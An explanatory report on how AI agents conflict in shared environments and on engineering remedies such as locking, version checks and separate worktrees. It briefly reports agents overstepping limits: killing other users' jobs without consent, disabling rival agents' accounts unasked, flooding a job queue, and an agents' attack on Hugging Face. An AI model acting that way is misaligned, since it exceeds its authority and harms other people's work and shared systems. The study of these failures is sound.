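# Conflicts between AI agents, and with the online services they use, in shared environments

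## What it means for AI agents to conflict in a shared environment

An AI agent is a system that takes actions to carry out an instruction. Today it is usually a large language model with software tools attached. Agents now book restaurant tables, edit code and run jobs on company servers, in environments they share with other agents, people and ordinary programs. Sometimes one agent's actions interfere with another's, or with a service built for human visitors.

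A hypothetical restaurant booking illustrates most elements of a conflict between agents. Ana and Ben share a booking for six people at 7:00. Ana's train is late, so she tells her assistant to move dinner to 8:00. Ben has invited two more friends, so he tells his assistant to change the booking to eight people. Both assistants open the booking at about the same moment and read "six people, 7:00". Ana's assistant checks that a later table is available and saves "six people, 8:00". Ben's assistant, which has meanwhile been looking into larger tables, then saves the whole record as it first read it, changing only the number of people, so the booking becomes "eight people, 7:00". Both assistants report success, but Ben's has overwritten Ana's change, even though the restaurant had room for eight at 8:00.

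*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word *principal* for whoever an agent acts for. Ana and Ben are the principals here. The *operator* is whoever deploys and configures the agent. In this case that may be the company that sells the assistant, and in others it is the principal or the principal's employer. The booking system is a *shared environment*, meaning any system whose contents or capacity more than one party can read, change or use up. The booking record is *shared state*, the data that one party can change for the others.

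Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a write as an action that changes the environment and a read as one that doesn't. Opening a file is a read, while sending a message is a write because it alters the recipient's mailbox. An agent's reasoning changes nothing outside the agent, and no other agent can directly alter it. The drawback, as Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent*, is that a value an agent has read stays in its context (the running text the model works from) as a fixed premise until something makes the agent look again. Ben's assistant acted on a *stale read*, which is information that another party has changed since it was read. As a result, the assistant silently overwrote Ana's change, an error called a *lost update*.

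Something close to this happened in tests reported in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 simulated users one shared food order or booking, and each user an agent. One user in every group had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 65 to 77 percent of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that went against the request. The request was sent to the agent that finalised the order in 94 to 99 percent of completed runs, but it was in that agent's context at the moment of ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. A single agent serving everybody honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did, though the analysis does not establish that the overriding edits caused this gap. Paliskara and colleagues note that DoorDash's command-line tool already lets several people's agents add to one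 group cart, so the setting is plausible.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate and how far their objectives coincide. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents have the same objective but fall short of it. *Conflict* is any outcome among agents with partly different objectives that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some agent could have done better without making the others worse off. *Collusion* is cooperation where people want competition, as when pricing agents keep prices up together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the same three failures.

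Agents have "the same objective" only if they win or lose together, which excludes two agents that each want the same prize. To show that even teammates can fail, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, one on American driving conventions (pull right for an ambulance) and one on Indian conventions (pull left). The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the fine-tuning. The design nearly guarantees that result, and GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the experiment illustrates how such failures can happen but provides little evidence of how often they do.

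The booking doesn't fit this scheme well. Ana and Ben want different things, so the scheme counts it as a conflict, yet one booking would have satisfied both. For whoever has to repair the arrangement, whether all the instructions can be carried out matters more than whether the objectives differ. A *coordination failure* is a bad joint outcome among agents whose goals are compatible, as happened with Ana and Ben. A *goal conflict* is a bad joint outcome that arises because the instructions cannot all be carried out. If Ben had insisted on 7:00, this would have been a goal conflict, and somebody would have had to choose whose instructions to follow, however well the agents saved their records.

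The scheme also does not single out cases in which an agent meets a service or person that did not expect agents at all, such as a small web shop or a clinic's receptionist. This can happen with only one agent involved. The shop's owner has no strategy towards agents, having never thought about them. The agent breaks the owner's assumptions about visitors, for instance that they come one at a time and give up after a few tries. Hammond and colleagues give an example that would fit here, although they classify it as conflict. An assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest.

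### When competition becomes conflict

Two agents want the last seat on a flight. The airline sells it to whichever pays first, and the other agent gets a sold-out notice. One traveller is disappointed, but nothing has failed, since giving the seat to the other traveller would only move the disappointment. Competition of this kind becomes a conflict when at least one of the following holds:

- an agent destroys work that somebody still wanted and that no agreed rule let it touch;
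- an agent breaks a rule of the environment;
- everyone ends up worse off than under some order of actions open to the same agents (in the weak sense that at least one party could have had more, and none less).

The last condition is close to Hammond and colleagues' definition, but it is too narrow to stand alone. Suppose the losing agent breaks into the airline's records and gives the seat to its own traveller. One person still flies and the other does not, so the outcome is still on the Pareto frontier. The break-in counts as a conflict only under the condition about rules.

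The restaurant example is a harder test. If one person's assistant holds a table everywhere and no restaurant forbids it, that is bad manners, but none of the three conditions clearly holds. Suppose instead that a town has 20 restaurants with 10 tables each, and 200 parties want dinner, so there is a table for every party. If every party's assistant tries to hold one table at each restaurant, the first ten assistants take all 200, and the other 190 parties find the town full until the cancellations come in. Each party was certain of a table and now has a 1 in 20 chance of one, so everyone is worse off. This comparison only works if it is made before anyone knows who arrives first, because the ten parties that get tables lose nothing.

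Agents can be in conflict even when one's interference with another raises the overall score. In another environment in *Worse Together*, agents ran jobs for different researchers from a shared budget of computing tokens that was too small for all of them. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while those built on Claude Opus 5 never did. A Claude model judged whether there was consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its verdicts against human ones. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. By the test above, this is still a conflict, because an agent killed a job that its owner wanted and that nobody had authorised it to touch. A human administrator might well have cancelled the same jobs, but would have had the authority to do so. If the laboratory's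 rules let any agent cancel low-priority work, the same cancellation would be ordinary scheduling.

One agent can also undo another's work without being in conflict with it. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, studied Wikipedia's maintenance bots and treated one bot's reversal of another's edit as a sign of conflict. The press took up this interpretation, for example in Popular Science's *Wikipedia bots spent years fighting silent, tiny battles with each other*. GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* replied that routine maintenance requires bots to revert each other, because an edit can be temporary by design or Wikipedia's practice can change. An operator who wants to count conflicts therefore needs to know whether anyone still wanted the reversed edits, as well as how many reversals are in the log.

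### What language models change

Tsvetkova and colleagues define a bot as a persistent, autonomous and reactive program whose code runs continuously. Language-model agents also meet that definition, but they conflict in ways that older bots mostly did not.

One reason is that agents take longer between reading a record and writing it back. A conventional program can do both within milliseconds, while an agent reasons for seconds or minutes in between. Suppose other parties change the record at random, six times an hour on average. The chance that at least one change lands in a gap of length *t* between the read and the write is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of change. That is about 1 in 60,000 for a program with a 10-millisecond gap and 26 percent for an agent that reasons for three minutes.

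Agents also have an open-ended range of actions. A repricing bot can only set prices, while an agent with a command line can do whatever the command line permits. Such an agent plans as it works, so its operator often cannot list in advance what it will affect. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents had instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. Some of them disabled the others' user accounts, though nobody had told them to do so or given them a special tool for it.

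An operator can start many instances of one model about as easily as one, and these instances tend to make *correlated choices*, meaning that they choose the same thing because they reason alike or see the same information. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Duplicate names are only a nuisance, but many agents using the same strategy can exhaust a system. When agents had to get jobs through a queue of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that queried it 30 times a second, and one run ended with 2.4 million job requests and 117 accepted jobs. Anthropic expects agents outside its experiments to vary more, since they will have different makers and histories.

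Finally, agents often visit websites without disclosing that they are AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 deployed agents it covers. The makers of only 7 publish stable identifying strings and network address ranges that a website could use to recognise the agents. This matters more as visits increase. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) reports that page fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold over 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites.

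### Safe one by one, unsafe together

Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, argue that agents that are each well made and well behaved can still cause problems together, especially when they meet without knowing of each other. Their clearest example is from 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon priced the same book automatically. One set its price at 0.9963 times the other's, to be just the cheapest. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the cheapest, presumably because it did not own a copy and planned to buy one and resell it at a profit. Each rule was sensible on its own, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9963 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2659 every day, and *The Making of a Fly* reached $23,698,655.93. A third seller with a fixed price would have stopped the climb, so anyone reviewing the two rules would also have needed to know who else was selling the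 book.

Chiodo and Müller add that N systems have N(N − 1)/2 possible pairings, so 20 systems have 190 and 40 have 780. This is an upper limit on how many pairs could conflict, because most pairs never touch the same data. They describe their work as an early concept paper and argue from examples.

Lyu and colleagues recorded a better-documented example with language-model agents on a live Kubernetes cluster, a set of machines on which software starts and manages many services. A faulty update had left three services on a bad version. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a "canary" for one of them, a trial copy that will take a small share of live traffic, by mirroring the version then running. A listed the cluster and noted the three faulty services. B read the bad version at 4.5 seconds and created the canary from it at 6.1 seconds. A repaired its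 three services at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the canary stayed on the bad version, waiting for traffic. Running the tasks one after the other, in either order, would have prevented this, because B would have copied the repaired version or A would have found and repaired four faulty services. Lyu and colleagues stress that neither agent made an error of reasoning, and inspecting either one alone would not have revealed one.

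*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves a related claim. If a forbidden result requires two capabilities at once, and two agents have one each, neither can reach it alone but together they can. The proof concerns pooled abilities, not accidents, so it would not have predicted the canary. It does show that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe.

Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where greater ability can serve the clashing aims. Anthropic concludes that neither intelligence nor alignment in individual agents is enough to produce coordination, although some of its newer models settled the three-language dispute peacefully far more often than older ones did. Most of this evidence comes from experiments, and the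 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) called the evidence from deployed systems limited. Paliskara and colleagues point to this year's attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but those agents were working towards a shared goal, so the attack is evidence that many agents together can do serious harm rather than evidence of conflict between agents.

### How many of the agents the operator controls

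An operator's options for handling these conflicts depend on how many of the agents it controls. A company that runs every agent in its own code repository can divide the work, fix the order in which agents act, or replace many agents with one. The last option can be effective. In the token-budget test, a single Claude Opus 5 agent serving all the researchers reached 64 percent of the best achievable value, while separate agents that could message each other reached 30 percent.

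An operator may control only some of the agents in a shared environment. For example, an open-source project may run its own maintenance agents and also receive changes from contributors' agents. The project can organise its own agents as it likes, but that arrangement binds the contributors' agents only if the repository enforces it or their operators agree to it.

The operator of Ana's assistant controls only that agent and probably does not know that Ben's assistant exists. It can make its agent reread the booking just before saving, change the time but not the number of guests, and check the booking again afterwards. Ana would still have lost her change, because Ben's assistant saved last and from an old copy. Preventing that was up to Ben's operator or the booking system, which could have refused the outdated save.

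## Deciding what agents should share and what to keep separate

An operator that runs several agents can prevent many conflicts before starting the agents by working out where their work will overlap and removing any unnecessary overlap. This requires listing everything that each agent reads, writes or uses up. It also requires noting, for each item, who else uses or changes it, whether the agent could notice them, whether anyone can undo a change, and who outside the company would suffer from a mistake.

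Suppose a company sells kitchenware online and runs three agents. The pricing agent compares competitors' prices every hour and sets the shop's own. The support agent answers customers' emails, changes or cancels their orders and pays refunds. The stock agent orders from suppliers and takes sold-out products off sale. Their inventory might look like this:

| Item | What the agents do with it | Who else touches it | Could an agent notice them? | Can anyone undo a change? | Who outside could suffer? |
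|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product records | Pricing agent writes prices; stock agent writes availability; support agent reads both | Staff who edit descriptions | Only if the record shows when it last changed | Yes, but not the sales made in the meantime | Customers who pay a wrong price |
| Customers' orders | Support agent changes them; stock agent reads them | Customers, warehouse staff | Yes, from the order's status | Until the parcel leaves | The customer |
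| Refunds | Support agent pays them | The bookkeeper | Yes, if it reads the payment history first | Rarely | Mostly nobody; the company loses the money |
| Emails to customers | Support agent sends them | Marketing staff, from another system | No | No | Customers who get contradictory promises |
| Supplier orders | Stock agent places them | The purchasing manager, by phone | Not until somebody records the call | Until the supplier ships | The supplier |
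| The shop software's limit on requests per minute | All three use it up | The checkout page | Only when the software refuses a request | No, but the allowance renews | Customers who cannot pay |
| Competitors' websites | Pricing agent reads them and uses up capacity | Other visitors and agents | Barely, from slow replies | No | The competitors and their visitors |
| Each agent's private notes | That agent reads and writes them | Nobody | Does not arise | Yes | Nobody |

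The operator should fill in the second column using both each agent's instructions and its account permissions, since an agent may use any permission it has to reach its goal. If the support agent's account can edit prices, it belongs in the first row as a writer, even though nobody asked it to set a price. Removing that permission has almost no downside.

The lost update from the restaurant booking could also happen in the product records. If the pricing agent and the stock agent each save the whole record, the stock agent can restore an old price, or the pricing agent can put a sold-out kettle back on sale. If the software can save single fields, the operator can let only the pricing agent change prices and only the stock agent change availability.

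The stock agent may order 200 pans from a supplier an hour after the purchasing manager ordered them by phone. Rereading its data won't prevent this, because the phone order isn't recorded there. Either the manager needs to record orders before phoning, or the agent needs to do all the ordering.

A list of only writes would leave out the competitors' websites, because fetching a page counts as a read under Yang and colleagues' definition. But each fetch still uses capacity on a server that someone else pays for. Emails deserve the most caution because they can't be unsent and customers rely on them. It makes sense for one party to send all emails about a given order, even if replies then take longer.

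### Separate copies, assigned files and self-assignment

Most of the evidence on whether agents should share comes from programming, where files are easy to copy and tests show whether the combined result works. Git, which most software teams use to record versions of their code, can give each agent a *worktree*, a folder with its own copy of the files. Each agent works on its own *branch*, a separate line of changes, without seeing or disturbing anyone else's unfinished work. When the agent has finished, somebody merges its branch into the main version. Git automatically combines changes to different places and reports a conflict if two branches changed the same lines.

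Worktrees share one stored history, so creating one takes almost no time or disk space. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that with worktrees, conflicts appear at the merge, where standard tools detect them, instead of silently corrupting work in progress. But worktrees separate only files, so two agents that test their code against the same database can still interfere with each other.

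Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, built a system called CAID. A manager agent works out which parts of the code depend on others, and assigns a task only once everything it depends on is in the main version. Each engineer agent works in its own worktree, runs the relevant tests and submits its changes. If the changes conflict with the main version, the same engineer fetches the latest main version and resolves the conflict. To test whether the worktrees mattered, Geng and Neubig also put the engineers in one shared folder, where the manager assigned them different files and warned them not to interfere with each other.

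On PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents write code to reproduce published papers, a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent scored 57.2 percent. Engineer agents scored 55.5 percent in a shared folder and 63.3 percent in separate worktrees. Yang and colleagues cite these scores as evidence that controlling simultaneous changes affects results. The gap between shared folders and worktrees was smaller on Commit0-Lite, which asks agents to write 16 Python libraries. Engineers scored 56.1 percent in a shared folder and 59.1 percent in worktrees, both higher than the single agent's 53.1 percent. Geng and Neubig's explanation for the better shared-folder result is that the libraries come with a file structure the manager can divide, while on PaperBench the manager has to infer one from the paper.

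The PaperBench result is fairly fragile. The single agent did better than CAID on 7 of the 20 papers, and CAID's average gain is barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.046). No significance test covers the comparison between worktrees and a shared folder, which is the one that matters here. CAID also cost twice as much as one agent on PaperBench and more than four times as much on Commit0-Lite, and it took longer on both, partly because merges still happen one at a time.

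How well fixed assignment works, with or without separate copies, depends on how the work is divided. On one of the libraries, simpy, four CAID engineers with a file each passed 92.1 percent of the tests. When Geng and Neubig allowed eight engineers, the manager assigned several of them different functions in the same file, and the score fell to 44.3 percent, compared with 77.9 percent for a single agent. Each score comes from a single run, but the cause of the drop, engineers sharing files, is easy to see.

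An operator can also let agents divide the work themselves by claiming tasks from a common list. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared this with assigning tasks in advance. Each team had up to five copies of one model and worked on twenty small programming tasks, each a single function in its own file. Teams with assigned tasks had a median speedup of 1.36, meaning they took about 74 percent as long as one agent. Self-assigning teams had a median speedup of 0.88, so they were slower than one agent, and they failed a median of 19 tests along the way, against 4 for the assigned teams. Agents edited the same file at once, rewrote files that a teammate had finished, and started on functions whose prerequisites did not exist yet. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round, and one planned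 to round to two decimal places while another planned to round to three.

Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design. A program that already knew every dependency assigned the tasks and gave each chain of dependent tasks to one agent. A manager that has to discover the dependencies will do worse. In one of Geng and Neubig's runs, the manager never assigned a file critical for passing the tests, and the team passed 8.7 percent of them, against 34.3 percent in a run where the manager did assign it. On the other hand, the results make the self-assigning teams look better than they were, because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that hit a limit on the number of rounds, which happened 91 times, always with self-assigning teams.

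The one advantage of self-assignment was less waiting. In each round, the average agent waited 1.42 seconds for the slowest teammate, compared with 2.64 seconds under fixed assignment, because a quick agent could take over work that a slow one had not started. An operator can get some of this benefit by assigning only the current tasks and handing out the rest as agents finish, as CAID's manager does.

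Parts of a task that have to wait for each other limit how much time extra agents can save, however well the work is divided. Mieczkowski and colleagues calculate this limit with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel, *n* agents can be at most 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*) times as fast as one. For five agents, that is 3.6 times as fast if 90 percent of the work can run in parallel, 1.7 times at 50 percent and 1.2 times at 20 percent. At 20 percent, an operator would do better with one agent than paying for five to save at most a sixth of the time. The teams of agents that Mieczkowski and colleagues tested mostly stayed below these limits.

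### Anthropic's swarm experiments

Anthropic's August 2026 report describes two larger experiments on this choice. The company is reporting on its own models, so its figures are weaker evidence than an outside replication would be.

In the first experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities. They all had the same instructions, and each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). The agents could talk on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each finding was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that could not talk to each other and assigned each of them a section of the code. With the model Mythos Preview, the agents that shared a forum found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

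This works out to about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability for the swarm and 310,000 for the independent agents. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to look only in each project's core directories, and about half of the vulnerabilities the swarm found were elsewhere. If we count only the vulnerabilities in the core directories but include all of the swarm's tokens, the swarm used roughly 200,000 tokens per vulnerability. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable by this measure.

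Unlike the independent agents, the swarm could both communicate and choose where to look, so the totals are weaker evidence about sharing than they seem. A fairer test would let independent agents search the whole code too. The experiment does show that the methods complement each other. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, and the independent agents found 9 that the much larger swarm missed, so an operator with money for both could run both.

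Agents hunting for bugs barely depend on each other's work, since a bug one agent finds still counts if another agent overlooks something. Anthropic's other experiment used a task with many dependencies. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent again had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. To add its changes to the main version, an agent opened a *pull request*, a proposal to merge its branch, which others can inspect before the merge.

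Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the swarm had merged by the end, and how much agents worked on the same files. An agent's code-sharing score for a file is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. Its overall score is the average across its files, weighted by the proportion of each file that it wrote. For example, an agent that wrote 90 percent of one file and 10 percent of another scores 0.1 and 0.9 on those files, so its overall score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent scores zero if no other agent wrote any code in its files.

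The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files and left most of their pull requests unmerged. In the 80-agent runs, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because the typical agent didn't share files with other agents. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high fraction of its pull requests while sharing a fair amount, and even its sharing score was low in absolute terms.

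The experiment doesn't show whether Sonnet 5's way of working is the best, because the games were bad with every model. They did not run at a speed suited to people, and players could not understand the interfaces. A high merge fraction shows that the changes were merged, but it is little evidence that they belonged together. Telling the agents which teams to form, or naming one of them chief executive, also made little difference. If agents don't share their files and the product works, an operator has no reason to push them to share.

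### What separation costs

Agents that cannot see each other's work may duplicate it. Copies of one model are especially prone to this, as when 18 of Anthropic's agents picked the same branch name. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed merges between agents' proposed changes on the code-hosting site GitHub and reports a textual conflict rate of 19.8 percent between instances of the same agent. In about 42 percent of the conflict signals, either one agent had deleted a file that another was editing, or both had created a file with the same name. Someone then has to discard or reconcile one side's work. A list of which agent is doing what would have prevented many of these conflicts.

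Git reports conflicts like these, but not conflicts between changes that fit together as text and contradict each other in meaning. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example that could come from the kitchenware shop. One programmer makes pages load faster by having the shop's software store a copy of each price after the first lookup, and makes the existing price-update function delete that copy. Another programmer, who has not seen this change, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. Each change works alone, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict. But when the company uses the new function to cut a price from 100 to 80, customers still see 100 because the function does not delete the stored copy.

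Xia and colleagues ran two tests of how often this happens with agents, with very different results. In the first, they built tasks on 12 functions from Django, a widely used framework for websites. One change altered how a function had to be called, and an agent that could not see the change wrote code that used the function. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. In the second, they took 417 pairs of changes that Django's developers had already accepted and had agents redo each change separately. Combining the changes caused a failure in only one of 834 runs.

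Neither rate is a good estimate for an ordinary team, because the constructed tasks make failure almost certain for an agent that cannot see the other change, and review had probably already made the accepted changes compatible. The effect of telling the agent about the other change is easier to judge. When it received a short message describing that change, 89 of the 108 constructed runs succeeded. But a program generated those messages from the finished change, so they were complete and accurate. An agent that is still working might not yet know what to announce.

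Dividing work among agents can also leave a necessary part unassigned. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a main agent rebuilt the interpreter for the Lua programming language. It wrote the core itself and gave each of the nine standard libraries to a subagent, an agent it started for that job. A single agent doing the whole task passed 76 tests that the team failed. The team failed 69 of these because two libraries needed access to a part of the core that records which functions are running, and no agent had provided that access or been assigned to.

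This overhead helps explain why extra agents often improve results so little. Lyu, Yin and Zhang gave OpenAI's coding agent 60 randomly drawn tasks, which involved building whole programs or libraries, and let it start subagents that worked in the same folder. The share of hidden tests passed rose by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better. Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but the gain there fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks its own work for longer when it works alone. CAID's gains were measured with models about a year older, so they may overstate how much dividing the work would help today.

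### When separation is enough

Keeping agents' work separate is enough when the operator can copy or split what they work on, the parts rarely depend on each other, and someone tests the combined result. Searching separate projects for bugs easily meets these conditions. Building one program can meet them too, if the operator first decides how the parts will connect and makes one agent responsible for each connection. The tests after a merge should include inputs that neither agent tried. Lyu, Yin and Zhang examined 15 cases in which a multi-agent run had broken one feature while editing code that other features relied on. In 14 of them, the agent ran checks after the edit, but none of the checks used an input that the edit had broken.

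Agents can keep their writing separate and still share information. If each agent announces its finished changes and takes in the others' changes before starting its next task, stale reads become rarer, though they can still happen during a task. Sharing information uses tokens, and messages can easily turn into chatter. In one run by Mieczkowski and colleagues, 45 percent of the replies achieved nothing, and some only congratulated a teammate.

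The operator of the kitchenware shop can keep much of the agents' work separate. The pricing agent can prepare tomorrow's prices in its own copy of the price list, and the shop can then check them and apply them all at once. The stock agent can be the only one that handles supplier orders. But a second copy of a customer's order would go out of date, and giving each agent its own request limit would not make the server any faster. The support agent and the warehouse staff have to work on the same live order, sometimes in the same minute, so the shop still needs a way to keep their changes from conflicting.

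## Keeping simultaneous changes from corrupting shared data

Suppose a kettle in the kitchenware shop costs 100. One agent is told to cut the price by 10 percent, and another is told to add 5 for a higher delivery charge. If the discount comes first, the price goes to 90 and then 95. If the surcharge comes first, it goes to 105 and then 94.50. But if both agents read 100 and then save their results, the price ends at 90 or 105, depending on which agent saves last. That agent has acted on a stale read, and the other agent's change is a lost update.

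A result is *serializable* if running the same tasks one at a time, in some order, would have produced it. So 95 and 94.50 are serializable, but 90 and 105 are not. Lyu and colleagues apply this standard to agents and also require every read to return what it would have returned in that order. Ana and Ben's booking fails the standard because either order would have given them a table for eight at 8:00.

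Serializability does not determine which order is right, so if the 50 cents matter, the shop has to choose the order itself. Serializability can prevent coordination failures but not goal conflicts. If two agents have instructions to set different prices, one of them will fail whatever the order.

### A result that matches no order

In the Kubernetes case that Lyu and colleagues recorded, neither agent overwrote the other's work, but the result still failed this standard because no ordering of the two agents could explain what both of them saw. Agent B read the faulty version before agent A repaired it, so B would have to come before A. But A listed the services before B created its canary, and the canary was missing from A's list, so A would also have to come before B.

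Database systems apply the same reasoning in a general test. They draw an arrow from one task to another if both used the same item, the first task used it earlier, and at least one of them changed it. If the arrows form no loop, the result is serializable. The test is stricter than necessary, so a loop doesn't always mean the data are wrong, but here it did.

The problem was in what the agents read, so giving each agent its own things to change would not have helped. They already worked that way, since A changed only existing services and B created only a new one.

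Lyu and colleagues think no stronger model would have acted differently, since every step was correct when the agent took it. That may be too strong, because A's final check did list the new canary, and A judged it to be outside the incident it had to repair. A more careful agent might have reported a service running the version it had just removed from three others. But A could not have noticed the canary if B had created it after the final check.

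### How thinking time raises the risk

The chance of a stale read, as given earlier, is 1 − e^(−rT), where *r* is the rate at which others change the record and *T* is the agent's thinking time. If the record changes once every ten minutes on average and the agent thinks for five minutes, the chance is 39 percent.

Agents also tend to read widely, searching whole code repositories or listing every service on a cluster before they start. If an agent reads ten records and each changes every ten minutes on average, the chance that at least one changes during five minutes of thought is 99 percent. Most of these changes, such as a line another agent adds to a log file, won't matter to the agent's task, but software that compares versions cannot distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones.

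The simplest protection is for the agent to reread the records it depends on just before saving. If it saves five seconds after rereading, the chance that a given record is out of date falls from 39 percent to 0.8 percent. As Yang and colleagues point out, a faster model also helps, because it shortens the time between reading and saving. Neither measure eliminates the risk.

### Locking the data

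An agent can close the gap with a lock, which keeps other agents out while it works. In *two-phase locking*, a standard method in databases, an agent needs a shared lock to read a record and an exclusive lock to change it. Several agents can hold shared locks on the same record, but an exclusive lock blocks all other agents. Each agent holds its locks until its task ends, so no other agent can change what it has read or see its unfinished work.

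Locking causes little delay if a task takes milliseconds. But if the shop's support agent locks an order and then spends five minutes processing the customer's email, the warehouse staff cannot mark the parcel as packed during that time. Agents that read many records also lock many, which can lead to a *deadlock*, where two agents each wait for a lock the other holds.

Lyu and colleagues replayed the canary case with locks, and both agents took shared locks on much of the cluster at the start. Agent A then needed to change a service that B had locked, and B needed to add a canary to the list that A had locked, so after about 16 seconds neither could continue. The software cancelled B's work, and A finished its repairs. B restarted but had to wait for A's locks, so it spent about 21 seconds suspended. The canary ended up on the right version, but the two tasks took 53.1 seconds, slightly longer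 than the 50.2 seconds they took when run one after the other.

Locking works only if everyone who touches the data asks for a lock and each agent can identify what it will use. The software also needs a way to take back locks from crashed agents and to undo the changes of agents whose work it cancels. Unlike a live cluster, a database can undo those changes automatically.

An operator can reduce the waiting by locking smaller units. Yang and colleagues describe locking a single function in a program instead of the whole file, so that two agents can edit different functions at once. *ATM* (2026) proposes a related check that decides, before agents write, whether they may edit separate regions of one file at the same time. However, smaller locks require more bookkeeping, and functions that look separate may still depend on each other.

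### Checking for changes before saving

Agents can also work without locks and let the software check for conflicts at the end. This is called *optimistic* control because it works well when conflicts are rare.

For a single record, the software needs only a version number. Suppose the restaurant's booking is at version 12 when both assistants read it. Ana's assistant saves its change "based on version 12", and the booking system accepts it and moves the booking to version 13. Ben's assistant then tries to save a change based on version 12. The system refuses, so Ben's assistant rereads the booking, finds "six people, 8:00" and saves "eight people, 8:00". The system must compare the version numbers and save the change in one indivisible step, or another change could be saved in between.

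Checking only the record an agent is about to write would have missed the canary, because B was creating something new and its outdated information concerned another service. The software has to check everything the agent relied on. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that does this for files. It records the version of every file an agent has read and rejects a write if any of those versions is out of date, returning the current state so the agent can correct its work. Yang and colleagues recommend this kind of explanation over just telling the agent to retry, though it only helps if the model can interpret it.

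*MPAC* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents with different principals and includes a demonstration in which two Claude agents repaired a small web application. One agent committed a security fix while the other was still working from the old files. The coordinating software rejected the second agent's commit because it was based on those outdated files, and the agent redid its changes on top of the fix. This single staged example shows that the procedure works, but not how reliably.

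The main drawback is repeated work. An attempt fails if somebody changes the data before it finishes. If changes come at random at an average rate *r*, an attempt that takes time *T* succeeds with probability e^(−rT), so an agent needs e^(rT) attempts on average. With one change every ten minutes, a five-minute task takes about 1.6 attempts, or 8 minutes in total. A 30-minute task takes about 20 attempts, or ten hours. The operator can avoid this by having the software check each small step separately, but later steps may still rest on a plan the agent made from old information.

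In the canary case, B had begun by looking through the whole cluster, so all three of A's repairs counted as conflicts. B had to discard about 32 seconds of work, most of which was still valid, and the two tasks took 63.7 seconds. Optimistic control also assumes that an agent can keep its changes private until the check, but on a live cluster, a change has to take effect before the agent can see whether it worked.

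### Merging separate copies

Separate working copies only postpone conflicts until somebody merges the copies, and they would not have prevented the canary error either. If A and B had each started from a copy of the cluster, A would have repaired three services in its copy and B would have added a bad canary in its own. These changes don't overlap, so a merge would have combined them without reporting a conflict. Nobody can copy a live cluster and later merge the copy back, either.

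Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) merge changes automatically. Programmers use them in editors where several people type in one document. Each party has its own copy and sends its changes to the others. The data type allows only changes that give the same result in whatever order they arrive, so any two copies that have received the same changes are identical, as *AgentRoom* (2026) explains for a shared coding workspace.

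For example, if a stock counter starts at ten kettles and two agents each sell one, every copy of the counter ends at eight, whichever sale arrives first. But if one agent sets a price to 80 while another sets it to 90, the order matters, so the data type needs a rule such as keeping the write with the latest timestamp. All copies then agree on one price, and the other agent's change is lost. Even when the counter works correctly, its copies can agree on an impossible stock of −1 if two agents sell the last kettle at the same moment.

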